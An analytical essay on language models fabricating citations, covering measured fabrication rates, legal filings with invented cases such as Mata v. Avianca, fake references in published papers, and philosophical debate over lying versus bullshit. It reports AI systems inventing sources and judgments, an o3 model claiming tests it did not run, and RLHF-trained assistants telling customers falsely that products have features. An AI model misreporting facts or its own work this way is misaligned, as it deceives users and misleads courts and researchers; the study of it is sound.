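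The parts of an invented reference are often real. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied non-existent references in preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. Where the named authors were real people, they had published 69% more than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. A well-known researcher's name is a plausible guess for almost any paper in their field.

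The title of a real article usually appears in many places on the web, which is why the singleton theory has trouble explaining invented references. It also makes references easy to check, since one search usually finds a real title. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the title may be misspelled, or the source may be an old book or an article in a journal that the database doesn't cover. Even when a search finds the title, someone has to read the source to establish that it supports the claim.

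### Tests of models working from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites other early work, by Agrawal and colleagues, that found higher error rates, with over 70% for GPT-3 and under 50% for GPT-4.

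Naser tested ten newer models without search, asking each for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its citations, the lowest rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 56.8%, the highest.

Newer models did not always invent fewer references. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), but the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5). Within a generation, larger models did better. Llama 4 Maverick invented 33.5% of its references, compared with 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

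These rates are probably somewhat too high. They count a near match in the databases as a fabrication, but another model with web access checked 75 near matches and found that 71 were real. It also found that 8 of 75 references with no match were real. Such errors are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between models, though they could affect the order of closely ranked ones.

All ten models invented more citations when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text, so this is consistent with models inventing more when they know less. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives rates of 74.1% and 55.0% for the two kinds of request, both above the 42% rate for all citations. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references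 on major depression and 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

None of the ten models produced a formal citation in 3,030 replies when the prompts covered the same topics but did not ask for references. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. This is true in the narrow sense that a model can't invent a reference without giving one, but it doesn't explain why a model asked for references gives false ones instead of fewer.

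Models can also fabricate references when no one has asked for any. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI tool inserted a fake reference into one of his own papers while he was using it to polish the text. Several reviewers missed it before an editor noticed. A draft full of citations may prompt a model to add another.

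The best evidence of improvement comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the tests behind 50 published findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Two of the newest, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a reference when given the 2023 prompts. Queen and Zou classify the finding about fake references as "expired", meaning that by the end of September 2026 the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, in this case from 55% to 11% or less.

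Some models still invented references, and Queen and Zou can count a finding as "expired" even if the effect remains strong in a few models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that their blog post has not gone through peer review. The work repeats a fixed set of prompts, so it is weaker evidence about obscure subjects. Queen and Zou found that hallucination in niche fields and invented software packages had become less common but had not expired.

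### Search and sources that don't support the claim

A model with web search can copy a reference from a page it has found, so it should invent far fewer references. In *HalluHard*, the test built on multi-turn conversations, search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate. On the test's research questions, the rate of failures in which the cited source did not check out fell from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of failures in which the source did not support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

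With search, most of the remaining errors involved real sources. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but made up some of its contents. Such errors are harder to catch because a reader who looks up the title will find that the source exists.

The table compares these results with those from tests without search. The last column is a minimum, equal to the second kind of failure minus the first. The last two rows come from a study of web addresses.

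| Model and task | Search | Invented sources | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, literature reviews (2023) | No | 55% | Not given |
| GPT-4, literature reviews (2023) | No | 18% | Not given |
| GPT-5-mini, lists of references | No | 11% | Not given |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, lists of references | No | 57% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions | No | 39% | At least 45% |
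| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions | Yes | 7% | At least 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, web addresses | Yes | 3% | Not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research, web addresses | Yes | 13% | Not measured |

Differences between rows can reflect the task as much as the model. A request for a list of references on a narrow topic requires a model to recall many titles, while a request for a short review allows it to cite only works it recalls reliably.

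In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the links that ten models and agents gave in answers to research questions. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no saved copy, since a copy would show that the page had existed and later gone offline. By that test, the models invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links.

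The archive is incomplete, so the method wrongly counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone saved a copy. But for four OpenAI models with search, none of the roughly 110 dead links had a saved copy. If all of these had been real pages that went offline, at least a few would have been saved, so the models were probably composing some addresses instead of copying them from search results.

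"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that searched more simply. But the 10.7% figure covers only two agents, and most of the links came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for simple search, so product design seems to matter more than report length.

*GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and that turning on online search did not reliably lower it. One possible explanation is that models with access to search still sometimes answer from memory.

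Checking links afterwards worked better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. The tool checks only whether a page exists, so it would not catch the misdescribed sources.

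### Legal research tools

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) found that general chatbots answered specific questions about American federal court cases falsely at least 58% of the time. Legal research companies responded to such problems with tools that retrieve real judgments before answering. Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

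In those percentages, Magesh and colleagues counted invented cases together with answers that misstated the law or cited a real judgment for something it did not support. As with Claude Opus 4.5, a model can retrieve a real source and still describe it incorrectly. The tools in the study are older than the models of late 2026.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a database

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted purported copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations. A model asked to support one fabrication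 may produce another, as o3 did when it claimed to have tested its prime number.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found they had acted in bad faith, partly because they continued to defend the cases after others had raised doubts. Three years later, some lawyers were still asking a model to check its own output. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

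Search doesn't always protect lawyers from fabricated citations either. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Charlotin started his public database in April 2025 and added earlier cases, including *Mata*. Each entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated false material, usually a fake citation. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A filing with ten invented cases counts as one entry, as does a filing with one.

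By 10 October 2026 he had listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction.

### Whether court cases are still increasing

Published accounts of the trend seem to conflict. In December 2025, a headline by Doug Austin of the blog eDiscovery Today said that cases were speeding up "a lot". In June 2026, AFP reported an eightfold increase over twelve months, in a story carried by Medias24 as *Des tribunaux de plus en plus sévères face aux erreurs de l'IA*. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth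 by late November. According to the article, Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall.

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different periods. AFP compared one twelve-month period with the previous one, so most of the growth it reported could have happened in 2025. Annual figures for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. An annual total can keep rising even while the quarterly count falls. Coverage of the earlier period is probably also less complete, because Charlotin had to find those cases after the fact.

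The recent fall is uncertain because some cases are added late. Charlotin's total rose by 150 between 10 October and the article of 23 November, from 2,184 to 2,334. Only 117 cases are assigned to the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must have belonged to earlier quarters. The quarters are therefore almost certainly based on when each case was decided rather than when he added it.

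An older copy of the database shows roughly how many cases are added late. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. The November figures imply that about 1,630 had been decided by then, assuming cases were spread evenly within the second quarter, so about 175 were still missing. If the same number were missing in November and half of them dated from the third quarter, that quarter's count would rise to about 464, level with the first quarter's.

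The fall from the first quarter to the second is small enough to be chance. The fall to the third quarter is larger, but late additions could erase it. The fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to use. Even if all 175 missing cases belonged to the third quarter, that quarter's total would be only about a fifth above the first quarter's. The rapid growth of 2025 had therefore stopped, and a plateau fits the evidence better than continued acceleration or a proven decline.

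This conclusion applies mainly to the United States, which supplies about two-thirds of the entries and where Robert reports that court information is easier to obtain. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) describes a separate Canadian count of 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 from January to 24 September 2026. The daily rate in 2026 was almost twice that of 2025, though an annual comparison can't show changes within a year. People representing themselves accounted for 83% of the Canadian decisions. For Britain, Charlotin had 59 cases in June, while Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October by including suspected cases. Counts from different collectors can't be combined into one trend.

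### Non-existent references in papers

Researchers can search for fabricated citations more systematically in published papers than in court decisions, because they can check every reference instead of waiting for a judge to mention a fabricated one. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and repair badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

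Some real references still had no match, as they would have before chatbots existed. The researchers therefore counted as hallucinated only the rise in the unmatched share above its level before language models became widespread. This avoids accusing individual authors over an obscure book or a typing error. But if anything else since 2022 has made references harder to match, the method would count the additional unmatched references as hallucinated too.

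In an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and flagged a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. The rate stayed at about 4 per 10,000 papers through 2023, then rose to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

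The last row of the table converts their late-2025 figure into a share of references, using the average of about 39 references per paper.

| Collection | Date | Estimated share of references that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints | August 2025 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv, biology preprints | August 2025 | 0.21% |
| SSRN, social science and law preprints | August 2025 | 1.91% |
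| PubMed Central, excess of unmatched references | August 2025 | 0.27% |
| PubMed Central, references flagged one by one | Late 2025 | 0.013% |

The two estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz has called his team's results conservative, and a method that requires justification for every citation labeled fake will miss many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary matching failures have become more common. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the increase is much more certain than the rate itself. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for their four collections in 2025, but that figure depends on their higher rates and on projecting the trend from August to the end of the year.

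The share of papers with at least one non-existent reference has also risen, by between 2 and 23 percentage points in the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied. These are shares of papers, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of references in the table. According to The Decoder, an analysis of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 showed that leading AI conferences don't reliably catch fabricated citations.

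Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 2,564 papers in the *Lancet* audit had one or two, and 246 had three or more. This suggests that many researchers accept a model's suggestions without checking them all, though Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale. Researchers who cite invented references tend to have published less than others in their field. Papers by larger teams contain fewer invented references, which may be because a colleague who knows the literature notices a title that doesn't exist.

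Publishers rarely check whether cited works exist. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also found that when bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their non-existent references remained in the published versions. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had retracted or corrected 1.6% of the affected papers, and none of those actions dealt with the references.

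### Why the counts don't give an error rate

The number of cases in a database such as Charlotin's is roughly a product of four things:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an invented source × share filed uncorrected × share noticed and recorded*

The number of reported court cases depends on how often models invent sources, but also on how many filings are prepared with AI, how carefully lawyers check citations, and how often judges write about the fakes. If the use of AI triples while models become half as likely to put an invented source in a filing, the number of cases rises by 50%, other things being equal. A fall could mean that models have improved, but it could equally mean that lawyers check more carefully or that judges have stopped writing about each fake. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts receive, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

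The data can't be used to rank products either. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 466 listed the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT was the tool most often named, but it may simply have the most users. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable, but those tools may simply have fewer users.

The rates for published papers are calculated over all references, including the great majority that authors found without a model, so they cannot be used alone to work out how often models invent references. In August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were to works that did not exist. That would be the result if authors took 1% of their references unchecked from a model that invents 39% of them, or 10% from a model that invents 3.9%.

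Fake references can become more common in print even as the newest models invent fewer. According to UA.News, Topaz thinks the increase probably reflects wider use of language models, including older ones. Biomedical papers also typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so most of those published in early 2026 were written with models available by mid-2025.

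## Whether fabrication is lying, bullshit or honest error

Courts and journals can establish that a reference is false without knowing what happened inside the model that wrote it. But calling the reference a lie implies that the model in some sense knew it was false, and calling it an honest mistake implies that the model took it to be real. A third possibility is that whether the reference was real made no difference to what the model wrote, which is roughly what philosophers mean by bullshit.

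The choice of word matters in practice. A penalty for guessing can make a model less likely to answer when it is unsure, but it does little about a falsehood that the model rates as almost certain.

### Three definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is elsewhere. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but on this definition the prisoner still lied. The entry notes that several philosophers have denied the fourth condition, that a liar must intend to deceive.

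An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. In the encyclopedia's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If the claim is false but George doesn't think so, he isn't lying. He has made an honest error only if he also believes the claim. Someone who makes the claim with no view on whether it is true is neither lying nor honestly mistaken.

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts or about his own beliefs, but does deceive them about what he is up to (passage reproduced in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log). Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. This could well be true, but the politician neither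 knows nor cares whether it is, or whether anyone believes it, as long as they think he is sincere.

The table applies the three definitions to a language model. The last column lists evidence that would support each description.

| Description | What the model represents | What it aims at | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement is false | The user believing it | Information in the model contradicts the statement, and such statements are more common when they serve a goal |
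| Bullshit | Nothing that settles what it states | On Frankfurt's account, seeming sincere | The statement stays the same when the available facts change |
| Honest error | The statement is true | Informing the user | The same false answer recurs in different wordings, and the model relies on it in other tasks |

All three descriptions may require something that models lack. On one common account in the encyclopedia, even making a statement requires an intention about how the listener will understand the words. If models have no intentions, they can't make statements in this sense, so they can neither lie nor be sincerely mistaken.

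### What models represent when they fabricate

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether models can judge their own answers. They showed a model an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of confidence. In the larger models, this measure helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they could answer a question. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones.

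That method relies on what the model writes about itself, but researchers can also examine its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They collect hidden states from right and wrong answers and train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) found that the hidden states of models in Meta's LLaMA family differed between processing genuine and fabricated responses, and that this information could help reduce hallucination.

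*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found much of the information about whether an answer is correct in the words that give the answer, such as the name of a city. When a model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, a probe could often pick out the right one from a set of samples. The hidden states therefore contained the information even though it did not determine what the model usually wrote. But a probe trained on one kind of question often did badly on another, so the researchers had not found a single general signal of truth.

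In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had the correct knowledge and measured how certain they were. Across models and datasets, they found some hallucinations that were highly certain even though the model had the correct knowledge. Existing methods for reducing hallucination did not handle these cases well, which makes sense if those methods rely on signs of uncertainty.

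These cases resemble slips of the tongue. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia may still say "Sydney" when distracted, without lying or being ignorant. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) argues for separating these errors from those in which the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the tested facts but often failed to recall them without time to reason, so the distinction still matters for stronger models.

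Other researchers have looked for what determines whether a model answers at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) split the hidden states of Google's Gemma models into simpler components. Some were active for athletes, films and other subjects the model knew about, and others for subjects it did not know. Strengthening the "unknown" components made the assistant refuse questions about familiar subjects, while strengthening the "known" components made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The researchers had identified the components using the pretrained model, so post-training probably connected an existing signal to the assistant's refusals instead of creating a new one.

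*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, part of the network pushed the model towards declining to answer. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activated components that suppressed this default. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not, so the model declined to say which sport he played. When the researchers activated those components artificially, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

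This suggests one way a model can fabricate without trying to mislead. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model can't recall the requested fact, it will answer with whatever seems plausible. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce fabrications in one model, but not how many fabrications in ordinary use come from it.

### Why a decodable signal is not yet a belief

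A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Similarly, a scientist can learn about past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree has no beliefs about the weather. Researchers supply the labels "right" and "wrong" when they train the probe, and the pattern it finds may have no effect on the model's replies.

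The probe may also be detecting something other than truth, such as how popular the subject is. The 2025 study *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found 52% accuracy on the most popular subjects and 5% on the least popular. Suppose a program is given one right answer and one wrong answer, drawn from equal numbers of questions on these two groups, and has to pick the right one using only popularity. If it picks the answer about the more popular subject, and chooses at random when both are equally popular, it will be right about 79% of the time. It would seem to be a fairly good detector of truth, although it has no information about whether any particular answer is true.

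That study concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. Wrong answers with no link to the subject were easy to detect, but those based on an association with it produced hidden states much like those of correct answers. A probe may therefore miss errors about well-known subjects, which people probably ask about most.

The experiments that strengthened or activated components are better evidence, because they show that a signal affects what the model writes. But recognising a name is different from believing that a statement is false. The "unknown" signal for Michael Batkin carries no information about whether he plays chess. An answer would count as a lie only if it contradicted something the model represents about that answer, not just a general sign that the subject is unfamiliar.

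Beliefs also affect behaviour in more than one situation. Someone who believes a shop closes at five will say so however the question is worded, and will hurry to get there before five. Researchers could test a model for the same consistency by rewording the question, asking about something that follows from the answer, and setting a task that depends on it. Probes that fail on new kinds of question don't show this consistency. Models' stated confidence is also weaker evidence of belief than it first appears, because on Humanity's Last Exam it contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer.

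### The case for calling it bullshit

In a 2024 article, "ChatGPT is bullshit", the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that these questions about belief matter less than people assume. They define bullshit as any utterance by a speaker who is indifferent to whether it is true. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit does not.

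Hicks and his colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they come from a design meant to produce text that resembles human writing, and the text is accurate only to the extent that accuracy makes it convincing. They accept that the model will be right more often than chance, because people write more true sentences than false ones, but the same can be true of a human bullshitter.

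Their argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. They compare ChatGPT's development to the selective breeding of plants and animals, and argue that selection can give something a function directed at a goal, much as an intention is. In their view, ChatGPT's function is to seem like a person with something to say. If that function amounts to an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is. They acknowledge that this argument depends on disputed theories of mind. They also argue that the person using the program can be the bullshitter, like a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate.

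"ChatGPT is bullshit" rejects the word "hallucination" partly because models don't perceive anything. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when the output is false. The paper argues that the same process produces true and false sentences, so a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right.

The argument is fairly persuasive for a pretrained model, whose training rewards resemblance to text. It is weaker for a model that has been trained further. If selection gives a model its function, as Hicks and colleagues reason, the rewards in further training should affect that function. In *TruthRL*, for example, the model that lost points for errors learned to abstain, so by this reasoning its function includes avoiding falsehood. A model rewarded for pleasing raters who can't check its claims fits Hicks and colleagues' account of bullshit much better.

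Later evidence has also weakened one of their practical arguments. They took the poor results from connecting chatbots to search engines and databases as a sign that correcting a model's information does not address the problem. In 2026, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on *HalluHard*. A model that used sources only to sound convincing would be unlikely to improve that much. They could still reply that many of the remaining errors were claims the cited source did not support, as one would expect if the model used sources mainly to sound convincing.

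### Whether a system without aims can be indifferent

The most direct objection is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, argues that the article misapplies Frankfurt's idea to a system that isn't an agent. Fisher develops the objection more carefully. Hicks and his colleagues treat indifference as the absence of an attitude towards the truth, but one could insist that indifference is itself an attitude. The politician in her example could have checked whether the town's people made it wonderful, but chose not to.

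Fisher argues that even if indifference requires no attitude, a model without mental states may not be a speaker. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Hicks and his colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, that a rock doesn't care about truth either. They answered that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and appears to take part in a conversation.

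Fisher agrees that this difference matters and bases her definition on it. In her sense, a model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. The definition requires no intentions or feelings. It also excludes fiction, because someone who asks for a story isn't asking for facts.

Unlike Hicks and his colleagues, Fisher thinks a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. It described the fall, the photographers who captured it and Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. The next month, given the same prompt, it wrote that there was no record of this. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun checking its possible answers before giving them.

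Her example shows that the output changed, but the model may not have checked its claims. OpenAI might have trained it to doubt questions with odd premises, or the two replies might have differed by chance. The work on familiar names is better evidence of whether a model assesses its claims, because it examines the model's internal processes. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes answering depend on an assessment of whether the subject is familiar, not whether the answer is true. By Fisher's definition, the claim that Michael Batkin plays chess would probably still be bullshit.

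In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that Fisher and other critics either don't address the original argument on its own terms or address only part of it. He claims that the original argument has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and he uses philosophical accounts of function to explain where it goes wrong. He also presents evidence that the word "bullshit" is counterproductive in education because it clashes with current teaching practice and with efforts to reduce the harm from language models.

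His second point is about the word's effects, so it could be right even if the word is accurate. The objection about aims also applies to terms some critics may prefer. If a system without aims can't be indifferent, it can't lie or make a sincere mistake either, so "honest error" is no more literal than "bullshit". Fisher's definition avoids this problem by describing how the model produces a claim, which researchers can study without settling whether the model has a mind.

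### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a measurement. They set aside whether a model literally has beliefs or intentions and refer to its "effective" ones, meaning how it represents reality and which outcomes it prioritises. To estimate an effective belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to a statement being true. They then compare this with whether the model claims in its reply that the statement is true:

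*Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|*

The next table works this out for three invented models that hold the same four beliefs.

| Belief that the statement is true | First model's claim | Second model's claim | Third model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | True | False | True |
| 70% | True | False | False |
| 30% | False | True | False |
| 10% | False | True | True |
| Correlation | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
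| Bullshit Index | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The first model is sincere, while the second systematically claims the opposite of what it believes, which Liang and colleagues count as lying. Both have a low index because their beliefs determine their claims. The third model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs, so its index is high. The index therefore separates hallucinations that follow a false belief, which Liang and colleagues call honest mistakes, from those that disregard the model's belief.

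To see how RLHF changed this, the researchers used 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature but sees only the prices. In the three versions of each scenario, the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. The researchers compared two small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama 3 8B below give the share of replies before and after RLHF.

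| Information given to the assistant | Claims the feature is present | Expresses uncertainty | Claims the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not stated | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, the model claimed that the product had the feature about 76 percentage points more often when it did than when it didn't. After training, the difference was 30 points, so the model had become much less responsive to the facts but not wholly indifferent to them. On the original scenarios, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues argue that the model had not become confused about the facts, because training degraded its measured beliefs less than it weakened the link between those beliefs and its claims.

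The middle row is the closest to ordinary fabrication. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it admitted uncertainty in most replies before training and in fewer than one in ten afterwards. A lack of information doesn't explain the false claims in the last row, because the assistant's instructions contradicted what it told the customer.

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increased false claims more when the facts were unknown than when the assistant knew the feature was absent. Their test compares the odds of a false claim, which rose about 21-fold when the facts were unknown and 16-fold when the feature was known to be absent. The order reverses for the rate of false claims, which quadrupled when the facts were unknown and rose almost sixfold when the feature was known to be absent.

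A high index doesn't always mean indifference to truth. Suppose a model's beliefs about 100 statements are spread evenly from 0.5% to 99.5%, and it claims that all of them are true except the least likely one. Its index would be about 0.83, although it might be giving dozens of the statements it claims are true a low probability. If a person did this to sell something, many of those claims would be lies. The index describes a pattern across many claims, so it can't establish whether any one of them is a lie.

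The training was also an extreme case. It rewarded immediate customer satisfaction when the customer could see only the price, so a false claim could please the customer and go undetected. After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating. The experiment supports the claim that a reward with little checking can weaken the link between what a model represents and what it claims, but most commercial training combines several rewards, some of which are based on fact-checking.

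Liang and colleagues also used a language model to look for four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. After RLHF, unverified claims, the form closest to fabrication, rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios but by about 9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios and 4% on political questions. These figures are less reliable than those about product features because human annotators agreed little on the categories, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model grader did match the majority of annotators 70–90% of the time.

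The prompt can have a similar effect without any further training. When an assistant had to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason before replying raised unverified claims by 16.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lowered them for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. How closely a model's claims follow the facts therefore depends partly on its task, so a single score can't capture it.

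### A guessed birthday

The DeepSeek model gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. This is strong evidence against an honest error, because the model had no stable false date to report.

Lying is hard to rule out. If the model spread its probability evenly over the year, it gave the date it chose a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and so a 99.7% chance of being wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether assigning such a low probability amounts to disbelief, just as they disagree about whether someone with one ticket in a large lottery believes it will lose. But nothing suggests that the model was trying to make anyone believe in 3 July in particular. Fisher's kind of bullshit fits best, because the model answered a request for a fact with a date it had no means of assessing.

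The remedy for this kind of fabrication is to stop rewarding guesses, but the model also needs some way to tell what it doesn't know. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes metacognition, which here means a model's ability to judge its own knowledge.

If a popular web page gave the wrong date and the model repeated it however the question was worded, the mistake would instead be close to an honest error. Rewarding abstention would do little, because the model would not be uncertain about the date. The developer would have to correct the training data or have the model consult a better source. If training reinforces falsehoods in rewarded replies, as Atmakuru and Goyal found, it could turn a guess into this kind of consistent error.

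### An invented precedent

An invented court case is harder to classify, because a model may remember some of its parts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the false citations named a real airline. Anthropic's work on Claude suggests that a familiar name can make a model more likely to answer. That may have happened here, but nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT when it produced the citation.

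Asking a model the same question several times can also help distinguish invention from honest error. Agrawal and colleagues, who made some of the early counts of false references, repeatedly asked models who had written a given work. The models often recalled the right authors for real references but tended to name different authors each time for invented ones. A model that keeps giving different details about the same case is making them up, while one that always attributes a real ruling to the same wrong court has more probably stored a mistake.

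A slip of memory could explain a wrong volume number, but it hardly explains the purported judgments that ChatGPT wrote when the lawyers needed copies. Bullshit is a better description. If the user can also be the bullshitter, as one view holds, then a lawyer who files ChatGPT's output without caring whether the cases exist fits Frankfurt's account more literally than the software does.

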